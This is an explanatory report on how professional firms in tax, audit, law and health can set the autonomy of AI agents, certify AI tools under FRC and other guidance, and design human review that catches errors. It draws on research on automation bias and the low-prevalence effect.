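Mills describes five roles for a person working with AI, taken from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay by Feng and colleagues. As the AI does more, the person moves from doing the work to setting limits and overseeing outcomes. His examples come from consumer finance, but the roles also apply to professional work.

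| The person's role | Example from Mills | What the person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | AI summarises a product's terms on request | What to ask, and what to do with the answer |
| Collaborator | AI and customer compare savings products together | The plan, which they can change as they go |
| Consultant | AI builds a plan for switching products and asks for preferences | The preferences, and perhaps the final choice |
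| Approver | AI prepares an application or transfer | Whether to authorise each key step |
| Observer | AI carries out approved actions and logs them | The limits, and when to intervene |

Mills describes the consultant role inconsistently. In his executive summary, the AI recommends and the human decides, but in his diagram the AI leads and the human only gives guidance. A professional who supplied only preferences could hardly answer for the recommendation, so a firm that uses this label should say who decides.

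In the accountants' firm, the adviser and the solicitor are approvers. The pension specialist should be an operator, or at most a collaborator. None of the four tasks suits an observer, though chasing clients for missing bank statements would probably suit one.

An approver depends heavily on whoever chose which steps need approval. Suppose the agent asks for approval before submitting a tax return, but not before treating a £20,000 payment as a gift. The adviser who approves the return also approves that treatment, perhaps without noticing it.

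Mills does not predict that every task will move through all five roles, and he doubts that full autonomy would fit current regulation. According to *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, a briefing by the law firm TLT, he found that the Senior Managers regime is adequate when people are operators, collaborators or consultants. When they are only approvers or observers, the regulator may struggle to identify who was responsible in practice. TLT advises firms to specify what the person in the loop must do, what information they receive, when they can intervene and how they record a challenge. For the tax adviser, "compare each source of income with last year's return" would be a much better instruction than "approve".

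### Where professional bodies draw their lines

Professional bodies mostly regulate how their members supervise AI and let members choose which tasks to give it. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has the firmest rules. Its standard has bound members and regulated firms since 9 March 2026. *AI Readiness Across the Professions and What it Means for Insurers* (McArdle and Benz, 2025) calls it the first binding global standard on AI from a professional body. Firms must adopt AI governance policies, keep risk registers, document their due diligence and tell clients when they use AI. Surveyors remain personally accountable for the output. These duties don't bar a firm from giving an agent a task such as valuing a house, but the firm must be able to show how it assessed the risk.

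McArdle and Benz found no comparable standard for civil or structural engineers in November 2025. Britain's institutions for both professions were still exploring the subject, so their members had only their general duties to guide them.

Tax advisers in seven British bodies share a code, Professional Conduct in Relation to Taxation (PCRT). Members who do tax work must comply with it, according to *Professional bodies publish guidance on using AI for tax work*, from the Scottish accountants' institute, ICAS. The bodies added guidance on AI in January 2026. ACCA's *New PCRT guidance issued* says this guidance complements the code but does not replace it. The guidance is therefore advisory, but advisers who ignore it may struggle to show that they met the code's binding duty of care. If a complaint follows, the profession's disciplinary board applies the version of the code in force when the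 incident occurred, *Tax Adviser* reports.

AAT's *Topical Guidance covering the application of PCRT to the ethical use* (2026), the edition for accounting technicians, says members should treat AI output as if a less experienced junior colleague had prepared it. If software can prepare and submit a return with human review switched off, the guidance tells members to understand the options for review and notes that a check before submission can catch mistakes. Tax Adviser's *The ethics of AI* (2026) is stricter and advises firms to disable any function that submits documents without review. The difference matters for a firm with thousands of simple returns, because the stricter advice rules out the observer role for filing.

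Only the accountancy bodies deal with agents at any length. CCAB, a committee of five British and Irish bodies, issued its *statement to the accountancy profession on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (2026) as a consultation draft in June. The draft isn't binding, but the ethics code it interprets binds the five bodies' members. The committee invited comments before an online discussion on 25 September, according to ICAS's *CCAB launches AI Hub to support ethical AI use*.

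Under the draft, an accountant may delegate tasks to an agent but remains responsible for the outcome. The accountant must set the limits of the agent's "constrained autonomy", monitor the agent and be able to intervene. If safeguards cannot reduce an ethical threat to an acceptable level, the accountant must decline or stop the work.

CCAB's clearest limit is that auditors, to stay independent, must not make management decisions for an audit client. An auditor may break this rule by using an agent that makes such decisions on the client's behalf. An agent that chooses which suppliers to pay might be acceptable for a non-audit client but not for an audit client, however accurately it chooses.

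CCAB produced the draft with several AI tools, partly to provoke discussion. Its ethics group and technical specialists then checked the draft but missed a typo, "beach" for "breach", in a sentence about how agents should behave.

Health regulators have settled much less. *How to guide and regulate for health and social care professionals* (Smith, Ives and colleagues, 2026) reports on a February workshop with 17 service users and 16 people from regulators. Practitioners who use AI had separate events, so the organisers did not invite them. Participants wanted guidance to vary with the risk of each use, and many would rather have help applying existing standards than a new set of principles. They also warned against holding frontline staff solely responsible for faults in the wider system. Smith and colleagues say their summary of these points is not a set of recommendations.

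One group at the workshop compared AI notes with dictation, since doctors have always had to check and sign notes that somebody else typed. The comparison works for notes because the doctor remembers the consultation. It would work poorly for an agent that decides which patients a doctor sees first, because the doctor may know nothing about the patients the agent put last.

In September, 38 health and care regulators and registers joined their oversight body in promising shared principles, according to the Professional Standards Authority's *PSA publishes Joint statement of intent on AI regulation in health* (2026). The regulators have yet to develop the principles, Bone (2026) writes in *Pharmacy regulator among health bodies committing to joint guidance on AI regulations*. Meanwhile, under a position statement from their own regulator, pharmacists remain personally accountable and must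 always use their professional judgement when they use AI, Pharmacy Business reports.

### Decisions the law keeps for a person

Some American states have laws that reserve certain acts for people. Under California's Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025, only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may decide for a health insurer whether treatment is medically necessary. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity.

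A rule like this could achieve little if the doctor only clicked a button. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. California's law guards against this by requiring the decision-maker to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. An insurer can still have an agent collect the records.

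Illinois went further in August 2025 with a law on AI therapy. Licensed therapists may use AI for keeping notes and for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, but they need the client's written consent if the AI works from a recorded session. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Therapists may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, even if the therapist reads every word afterwards. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

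The Illinois law makes sense in terms of the four questions, because a client in crisis could come to harm during the conversation, before anyone reviewed the transcript. But the law applies equally to a dangerous chatbot and to one that a trial has shown to help, so better evidence cannot change what is allowed unless legislators act.

These laws may also change for reasons unrelated to evidence. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A firm that operates in several states should check each state's current law before it configures an agent.

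### Whether judgement must stay human

CCAB tells accountants never to use AI as a substitute for professional judgement. According to Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *Artificial Intelligence and trust in the Chartered Accountancy profession*, AI does not replace accountants' judgement, scepticism or ethical responsibilities. These statements could mean either that people judge better than agents, which evidence might disprove, or that a person must answer for the judgement, which would remain true however good agents became.

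The claim that people judge better than agents seems a weak basis for a permanent rule reserving work for people. Bank managers once decided personally who should get a loan, and lenders now use statistical scoring for much of that work. Human judgement can also be poor. When the FCA reviewed the advice given to British Steel workers who had left their pension scheme, it found that nearly half the advice was unsuitable. If an agent could do much better, insisting on a human adviser would harm the clients the rule was meant to protect.

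Agents are also improving quickly. Mills cites research that measures software tasks by how long they would take a person. The length of task that leading models could complete about half the time rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That success rate is still too low for a firm to rely on when filing tax returns. Mills adds that a model can do well overall and still be unreliable in the decisions that affect consumers most.

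The claim that a person must answer for the judgement is much stronger, but it doesn't require a person to make every decision. Someone can answer for choosing the agent, setting its limits and deciding how much error to accept, if they had the information to make those choices properly. Parliament has already accepted something like this outside the professions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make more significant decisions about people by automated means alone, as long as those people can contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

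A firm can limit an agent to a modest role even if the agent is capable of more. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* summarises the argument by Feng and colleagues that autonomy should be a deliberate design choice and not merely a consequence of what the agent can do.

How far a firm should relax its limits on an agent depends mostly on whether it can find out when the agent is wrong. A better agent makes fewer errors, but those it makes can be just as harmful and hard to undo. With tax returns, the firm can compare thousands of the agent's drafts with what advisers eventually submitted, and stop reading the simplest ones if the differences are trivial. With pension transfers, nobody will know for years which recommendations were right. Agreement with the firm's own specialists would be weak evidence, because human advisers wrongly told many members of the British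 Steel pension scheme to transfer.

A firm may also need to tighten its limits again. AAT advises caution with an updated tool until it has proved at least as effective as the earlier version. If the firm had let the old version submit simple returns by itself, an adviser should go back to approving them until the new version has met that standard.

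## Test and approve an agent before it is used

After a firm decides that an agent may prepare tax returns or choose contracts for an audit, it still has to test whether a particular product does the job well. It then decides whether staff may use the product for that task. This decision is a *use-case approval*, which auditors call certification. The partner who signs the audit depends heavily on it, since few partners could test an agent themselves.

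The most detailed public procedure is probably in the March 2026 guidance from Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC). The FRC wrote it for the technical teams that develop AI tools inside audit firms. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator, and as a statement of good practice rather than a reaction to poor audits. The guidance's two worked examples, both about an imaginary firm, show how a careful firm might reason but give no evidence of how many errors certification prevents.

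### Three kinds of risk to an audit

The most obvious risk is *deficient output*. A language model can invent facts, omit them, distort them, reason badly or contradict itself, and an agent can compound these errors. Because the model can process only a limited amount of text at once, the agent condenses earlier material, and its version of the goal may drift from what the auditor asked for. People can also cause deficient output. In an FRC example, an auditor tells a tool to assess each of a company's controls separately and then combine the results. The auditor doesn't tell it to look for weaknesses that several controls share, so it may rate the whole set too highly.

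*Misuse of output* happens when the tool's output is correct but the auditor misunderstands it. Suppose a tool searches a contract for leases and summarises those it finds. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the whole contract may never look for other obligations that belong in the accounts.

The remaining risk is *non-compliant methodology*, in which the firm's audit method falls short of auditing standards even though the tool works and staff follow their instructions. For example, an AI tool can examine every transaction where an auditor would test a sample, but it may provide less evidence about each one. The FRC accepts this as long as the method does not overstate how persuasive the results are. Accuracy tests alone won't reveal such a fault, so specialists in auditing standards need to help approve the tool.

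### Trading one safeguard against another

The FRC groups the safeguards against deficient output into design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review. Good design might split a long task into smaller steps, set fixed rules for what the agent may do without permission, or have one model criticise another's output. Education and governance include training, and policies on when staff may use the tool and whether they may write their own prompts (the instructions given to the tool). People can review the finished output or step in earlier, at control points.

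A firm may be able to review a tool's output less closely if the tool performs consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it. If staff write their own prompts, central tests are a less reliable guide to how the tool will behave, and the firm may need to review more of its output. The FRC also lets a firm tolerate more errors from a tool if the audit as a whole becomes less likely to reach a wrong conclusion. For example, a tool that reads every invoice and gets a few wrong might detect a fraud that a perfect check of sixty invoices would miss.

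These exchanges work only if the safeguards fail for different reasons. If the same specialists write the prompts, choose the test cases and train the staff, a mistaken belief they hold can go uncorrected in all three.

### Certification step by step

A firm certifies a tool for one use. It could define that use broadly, as "reading contracts", or narrowly, as "finding leases in property contracts". With broad definitions, the firm needs fewer approvals, but each approval takes more testing.

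The certification team then examines what goes into the tool. It usually can't inspect the model's training data, because suppliers may not share it, but it can check whether the standard prompts are clear and the documents the tool consults are complete and accurate.

The team next examines the tool's structure to see whether the steps suit the task, where small errors could multiply and where a person should step in. Suppliers may not reveal how their components work. The FRC does not treat this as a reason to reject a tool, but the firm may have to test it more. An outside assurance report can help, though it may not cover the firm's own use of the tool.

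Testing the output therefore often matters more than it would for ordinary software. The FRC suggests using normal cases, edge cases and cases that target known weaknesses, such as overconfidence. It also wants the cases to vary, because it is hard to predict where a model will do badly. For contracts, its imaginary firm adds deliberately ambiguous cases to see whether the tool refers them to a person. Many outputs are text with no single right answer, so assessors need set criteria to judge them consistently.

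The FRC sets no pass mark. In its approach, how well an agent must perform depends on how staff will use the output and who will check it. That is harder to apply than a number, but a fixed 95% accuracy threshold could be too strict for a summary that someone checks against the source and too lax for a decision that nobody checks. Firms in other fields also find it difficult to decide what standard to require. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) records that respondents asked whether 90% accuracy was sufficient compared with 95%, and whether an AI system had to match people or clearly beat them. One firm said that people seemed to expect near-perfection even where no human could achieve it.

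Before fully certifying the tool, a firm may release it to a few teams, who often still carry out the usual procedure in full alongside it. Doing the work twice is expensive, but it lets the firm compare the results on real clients, whose records are probably messier than a test set.

After approval, the firm monitors the tool's errors and any unexpected behaviour. The FRC says it may choose to recertify the tool if:

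- an update materially changes its performance;
- staff want to use it for a materially different task;
- problems appear;
- standards, regulatory guidance or the firm's policies change;
- a set period has passed.

The FRC leaves all of this to the firm's judgement. A firm would do better to make at least the first three compulsory, because a team that relies on the tool every day has little reason to volunteer for more testing.

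### A tool whose work the auditor checks in full

Auditors read the minutes of a company's board meetings to learn where its accounts might be wrong. The FRC's imaginary firm builds a tool that summarises the minutes and points out the most relevant parts. The tool labels each section, summarises each meeting, looks for themes across the whole period and combines the results. Its prompts instruct the model to give a citation for every point and to include anything whose relevance is in doubt.

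The firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors, and refines the prompts when it finds faults. It does not demand perfect accuracy, because the auditor must still read the minutes. It would tolerate fewer errors if auditors could rely on the tool's summary alone. The firm considers a more complex system that might let them do so, but doubts that current models would be consistent enough. A firm testing newer models might decide differently.

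The tool probably saves little reading. It mainly helps by directing the auditor's attention, and it may flag something the auditor would miss. Those benefits depend on the auditor still reading the minutes critically after seeing the summary, and only experiments on human review can establish whether auditors do.

### A tool whose choices nobody checks one by one

Auditors often check a company's revenue by testing a sample of its sales contracts. The FRC's other example is a tool that selects the contracts in which revenue is most likely to be wrong. A language model extracts terms such as bonuses and refunds, and answers harder questions, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer over time. An ordinary calculation then gives each contract a risk score, and the auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold.

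The model should refer a question to a person when it is unsure. When it doesn't, nobody checks whether each contract belongs above or below the threshold, and the auditor only considers whether the selection as a whole fits what they know about the client. The case for relying on the tool therefore rests mainly on its test results.

The FRC gives no figures, so this example uses hypothetical ones. Suppose a client has 1,000 contracts, 50 of them high-risk, and an auditor needs two hours to test each one.

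| | Lower threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts selected | 150 | 80 |
| High-risk contracts included | 45 of 50 (90%) | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| High-risk contracts missed | 5 | 14 |
| Staff time | 300 hours | 160 hours |

Both settings are far better than chance, since 80 contracts picked at random would include only about four of the 50. Under the stricter threshold, the auditor spends about four and a half hours for each high-risk contract in the sample. Lowering the threshold adds nine more high-risk contracts but takes another 140 hours, or nearly 16 hours for each one added.

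The assurance depends both on which contracts are selected and on how thoroughly the auditor tests them. Suppose the auditor finds nine in ten of the misstatements in the contracts they test. If a randomly chosen high-risk contract contains a misstatement, the auditor has an 81% chance of finding it with the lower threshold and a 65% chance with the stricter one.

The firm can't choose a threshold from these percentages alone. In the FRC's example, the firm starts with the total assurance it needs, allows for what other procedures provide, and works out how much must come from the tool. The stricter threshold might be enough if the auditor has also confirmed most of the revenue directly with customers, but even the lower one might not be enough if no other procedure covers the same risk.

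On a real audit, nobody would know that there were 50 high-risk contracts, so the firm has to estimate the tool's success rate from a test in which specialists have read every contract, including those the tool rejected. If the test contained only 50 high-risk contracts and the tool found 45, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would be about 79% to 96%. The firm might believe the tool found 90% of high-risk contracts when it actually missed a fifth of them. If the tool found 450 out of 500, the interval would narrow to between 87% and 92%.

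The FRC calls test performance "a good proxy" for performance in use, because no reviewer normally changes the result. But this holds only if the client's contracts resemble those in the test. Some respondents told the FCA that a model can behave very differently in live use from how it behaved in earlier tests. The referral system can also miss errors, because it works only when the model registers doubt, and the FRC warns that models can sound confident when they are wrong. The technical teams that advise on the weight of each risk indicator also help to evaluate those weights during certification.

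Auditors must stay alert for signs that the contracts the tool rejected are riskier than expected, but the FRC's example includes no routine sample of them. Adding one would be sensible, although the firm would learn little about a single client from a small one. With the lower threshold, five high-risk contracts remain among the 850 rejected, and a random sample of 60 has about a 70% chance of missing all five. The firm would learn more by combining samples from many clients.

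The FRC describes this tool as only partly agentic, because people designed its whole workflow. A more autonomous agent could reach the same contract by many routes, so the firm would need to run each test case several times and check the agent's actions as well as its answers.

### What approval cannot settle

An approval covers the version the firm tested. Suppliers increasingly build AI models into other products, and respondents told the FCA that these models may change continuously without users seeing it. The FRC wants firms to monitor updates and control whether they take effect, which they can do only if they know about them. A firm can negotiate for advance notice or the right to keep a fixed version. It can also rerun the same test cases every week, which should reveal a large unannounced change but could miss one that affects only rare cases.

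Approving two tools separately does not show that they work together. A few of the FCA's respondents said that firms often evaluate models one at a time but increasingly link them in agentic workflows. If the summary of board minutes fed automatically into the selection of contracts, the combination would need its own test.

No set of tests can include every kind of client either. Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the accounting firm RSM UK, who served on the FRC's technology working group, said in ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) that the possible inputs are too varied for anyone to guarantee the right output every time. The FRC's imaginary firm therefore restricts use of the contract tool, and the auditor must record whether the client, its revenue and its contracts meet set criteria. If the firm tested the tool on retail and software contracts, a team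 auditing a shipbuilder should probably choose its sample in the traditional way. The partner responsible for the audit needs to know the limits of the approval and be free to refuse a certified tool.

Certification also can't cover prompts that staff have not written yet. A firm can require staff to use a library of prompts that specialists have written and tested, though this gives staff less flexibility. In the board-minutes example, an auditor who wants to change a prompt can ask a central technical team whether the change is appropriate. A library suits a tool with one job, but if auditors can set an agent any goal, almost every task begins with an untested prompt. Approval then provides less confidence, and reviewers have more problems to find.

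### What auditors and their advisers think of the guidance

The specialists interviewed by ICAEW found the guidance useful but incomplete. Daniel Clark, who chairs the institute's Technology Faculty Board, was disappointed to find automation bias "buried in just a single paragraph". His criticism has some merit, because although the FRC mentions automation bias in several places, it mostly just tells firms that staff should be aware of it. Clark also wanted advice on dealing with vendors, since most AI tools in audit are features added to existing products, which means a firm may acquire one without deciding to buy it.

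Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and tech, said the guidance assumes teams of technology and methodology specialists, which smaller firms don't have. A firm with three partners can hardly build a test set of several hundred contracts, so it would have to rely on its supplier's tests or have people check much more of the output. Bukowski-Kruszyna reported strong interest in the guidance, although some readers found it dense.

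Lawyers at Kingsley Napley, writing in ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit*, advise firms to treat alignment with the guidance as a compliance priority, partly because the FRC calls the guidance a foundation for future work. A firm that skipped certification might struggle to defend itself after a failed audit, even though the FRC leaves most of the details to professional judgement. The FRC also points out that certifying a tool does not change who is responsible for the audit.

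### International and American standards

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) has chosen to publish guidance on AI tools instead of new requirements. It held eight roundtables in late 2025 with more than 240 participants, including regulators, firms and investors. Its *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026) reports that firms are adopting tiered certification, repeated testing and monitoring, but that their use varies significantly. The board thinks it can publish guidance sooner than a standard and update it as practice changes. However, firms with weak approval processes can ignore guidance.

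The first of the board's four guides, published in November 2026, covers basic concepts, responsibilities and risk assessment. According to IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*, the guide to quality management before deployment should follow in January or February 2027, and the guide to monitoring after deployment in July or August.

The IAASB (2026) is also revising its standards on audit evidence and on how auditors respond to risk. The changes it proposed in August are based on principles and avoid rules for particular technologies. Comments are due by 15 December 2026, and the board aims to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2027.

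In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies. In November 2025, board member Christina Ho said the PCAOB had fallen behind on technology and that firms needed clear principles for validating models, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). The audit firm Grant Thornton has also asked the board for clear guidance on auditors' use of AI. A year after Ho's speech, the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists no standard-setting project devoted to AI, but the board's staff are researching new technology and plan guidance on auditors' use of "super intelligence", their term for AI.

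The American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, has moved faster. In October 2026 it issued a practice aid with a section on audit firms' own use of AI tools (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). Its Auditing Standards Board is considering whether auditors need more guidance on generative and agentic AI, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects*.

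## Design human review that finds errors

Even an approved agent makes mistakes, and firms usually rely on a professional to catch them. The *detection rate* is the share of errors that reviewers find in the work they review. The errors they miss, called *residual error*, reach the client or the public.

Reviewers can miss most errors even when no AI is involved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes two trials in which peer reviewers read scientific manuscripts with planted flaws. In one, 221 reviewers found an average of two flaws out of eight, and 16% found none. In the other, 203 reviewers caught about a third of the ten serious errors, and 68% missed conclusions that did not follow from the results. These experts had no machine's advice to defer to, so a firm should not assume that its own reviewers would find nearly everything if they resisted automation bias.

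### Experiments with wrong AI output

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, and some of the starkest later evidence comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

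Language models also give reasons, which might make their mistakes easier to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician.

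The researchers gave half the doctors the six recommendations unaltered and planted errors in three of them for the other half. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in gave the first group an average of 85% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 20. If the errors lowered scores only in the three altered cases, the average drop in those cases was about 28 points.

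The trial had no group without AI, so some of the loss may come from lacking a correct hint rather than from being misled. But in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, participants were significantly less accurate with wrong advice than unaided.

Teachers sometimes fail to correct a wrong mark even when they have the information to work out the right one. For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers also saw a list of which of its five answers were correct, so they could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had.

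When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark, while those who thought an AI had given it ended up 1.6 points away. After adjustment, the AI label increased that distance by 22%. The label made no significant difference when the mark was too generous. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology deferred most to the harsh AI mark, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. The teachers had little at stake, since the only reward was a 50-cent donation to charity. Even so, the 1.4 points may be the more striking figure, because it means teachers left nearly half of an obvious three-point error uncorrected even when they thought the mark was a colleague's.

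Professionals do not always follow bad advice. In a study described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, wrong AI advice with a fluent explanation cut laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, while doctors' accuracy held steady. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A firm therefore can't assume its reviewers will catch errors at the rate found in a published trial, especially one from another profession.

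### Lawyers, auditors and programmers

In law, nobody has good figures on how often reviewers catch an AI tool's mistakes. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) finds that existing studies measure how often particular legal tools fail but not how easily a lawyer could detect the failures. The closest trial, at the University of Minnesota, tested how well about 100 law students used AI. In the last task, students had 20 minutes to revise their own memos with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*. Weaker memos often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse, Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports. The students whose memos got worse had accepted harmful changes to work they had written an hour earlier.

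Auditors seem less sceptical of a test that somebody else designed. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes an experiment in which auditors used a data test that contained a warning sign of fraud. Of those who had developed the test themselves, 54% asked for more work, compared with 26% of those who had inherited it. The test did not involve AI, but an auditor who uses an agent's output also relies on a procedure that others designed.

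They can also trust AI too little. Researchers writing for the Illinois CPA Society (2026) found that some auditors discounted good advice from specialists because AI had supported it. They then accepted more aggressive estimates from the client's managers. Distrust of the machine had made them less sceptical of the people they were auditing. Experiments on how generative AI affects auditors' own judgement are still at the planning stage in Holmstrom and Peters's proposal, *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*

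The most relevant test for code review comes from science. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted errors in research done by an agent and asked people to find them. Some participants had only the paper and the code. Others could also question an "audit agent", a separate AI with access to the full record of the work. The proportion of reported findings that matched the planted errors was nine times as high in the second group. Queen and colleagues built the system they were testing, and the ratio does not show how many errors participants missed. But the gap is large enough to suggest that reading finished code is a poor way to review an agent's work.

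### Why reviewers miss errors

A finished draft gives the reviewer a starting point, and people tend to adjust too little from a starting point, a bias called anchoring. At the hospital group NYU Langone, junior doctors edited a smaller share of AI-written discharge summaries than of summaries written by doctors. Senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the summaries that started as AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

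Fluent writing makes anchoring worse because it removes the usual signs of doubt. Rafael Patron, writing in Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026), imagines a partner who reads a trainee's AI-drafted research note, confirms that all six authorities are real and signs it off. A note written by the trainee would usually show where they were unsure, with a hedged sentence or a thin paragraph. The AI's note reads as finished throughout, so the partner gets no hint about which parts to check.

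Past accuracy also builds trust. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. People come to trust an agent in the same way over months of ordinary use. That trust is reasonable on average, but it doesn't help a reviewer spot the particular cases where the agent is wrong.

Missing context is a different problem, because reviewers cannot solve it by being more careful. Williams separates errors of commission, such as a misquoted judgment, from errors of omission, such as a controlling authority that the tool never found. A reviewer can check a quotation against its source, but nothing in the draft points to the missing authority. Williams argues that the only way to find it is to redo the research. The rental property missing from a tax return is also an error of omission.

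Finally, people are more likely to miss what they rarely see, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff screen luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They gave up searching sooner as tools became rarer.

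### How a better agent can make its reviewer worse

Suppose an agent improves until only one file in a hundred contains an error. The figures from Wolfe's volunteers illustrate what could happen across 10,000 files, though nobody has shown that people who review contracts or tax returns respond exactly as they did.

| Files with an error | Errors present | Share missed | Errors that escape | Files read per error found |
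|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 7% | 350 | 2 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 16% | 160 | 12 |
| 1% | 100 | 30% | 30 | 143 |

Clients are better off with the better agent, since far fewer errors reach them. But when the agent's errors fall tenfold, from 1,000 to 100, the errors that reach clients fall only about fivefold, because each remaining error is nearly twice as likely to get past the reviewer. An improving agent probably stops making obvious mistakes before subtle ones, so the share that reviewers miss may be even higher in practice.

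In an extreme case, more errors could get through review after an agent improves. If an agent makes 300 errors and a careful reviewer misses a fifth of them, 60 get through. If the agent later makes only 100 errors but the reviewer has stopped reading, all 100 get through.

A reviewer may stop checking for sensible reasons. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a task in which checking a line of a company's financial statement takes three minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, which saves time overall only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. Below that rate, someone who wanted only to save time would not check everything. A professional might still have to, because the firm saves the time but the client suffers the error.

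An AI reviewer in the study then did the task and found 32% of the planted errors with one check, 48% with three and all of them with nine. This is not direct evidence about people, but if they behave similarly, a few well-chosen checks would be much better than none.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that participants in an online fact-checking experiment put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. The same reviewer can therefore check too little and still overrule the AI too often.

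### Which changes to review help

One common piece of advice is to form a view before seeing the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), where 199 people recruited online chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide first, some had to wait before the AI's advice appeared, and some saw the advice only if they asked for it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than showing them the advice with an explanation did, but people liked the most effective designs least.

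A trial with doctors gives less support for answering before seeing the AI's analysis. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 American clinicians who used a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answer first scored 82%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference that small. On final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine points higher.

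The two results are compatible, because deciding first should help when the AI is wrong but have some drawback when it is right. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and their AI was usually right, so their trial mostly measured the drawback. A firm should therefore use this method only for judgements where an error would be serious and hard to see, like the pension transfer specialist's recommendation.

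The order also affects the AI's answer. When clinicians entered their three initial diagnoses first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A professional who wants an independent second opinion should write down a view but not share it with the agent until the agent has answered.

Checking cited sources takes little effort and is clearly necessary. The Solicitors Regulation Authority warned in August 2026 that relying on AI output is no defence for putting a false authority before a court. But the reviewer needs to check more than whether each case exists. Legal Futures' *Why law firms are getting AI supervision wrong* (2026) describes an English small claims appeal in which the authorities were real but had the wrong citations and did not support the points made. The other side's lawyers found the errors.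 To catch them first, someone at the firm would have had to open each case and compare it with the sentence that relied on it. That comparison doesn't reveal omissions, so the reviewer also needs to do a short search of their own.

Law students seem to learn to check AI output from bad experiences. In a survey of 380 Indian law students, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that those who had encountered several fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had encountered none. But people often overstate how much they check, and students who were already careful may have noticed more fabrications.

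Reviewing the agent's intermediate steps is more promising, though the evidence is easy to misread. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning did best, scoring 12 percentage points above those without AI and 7 above those who saw only the diagnosis.

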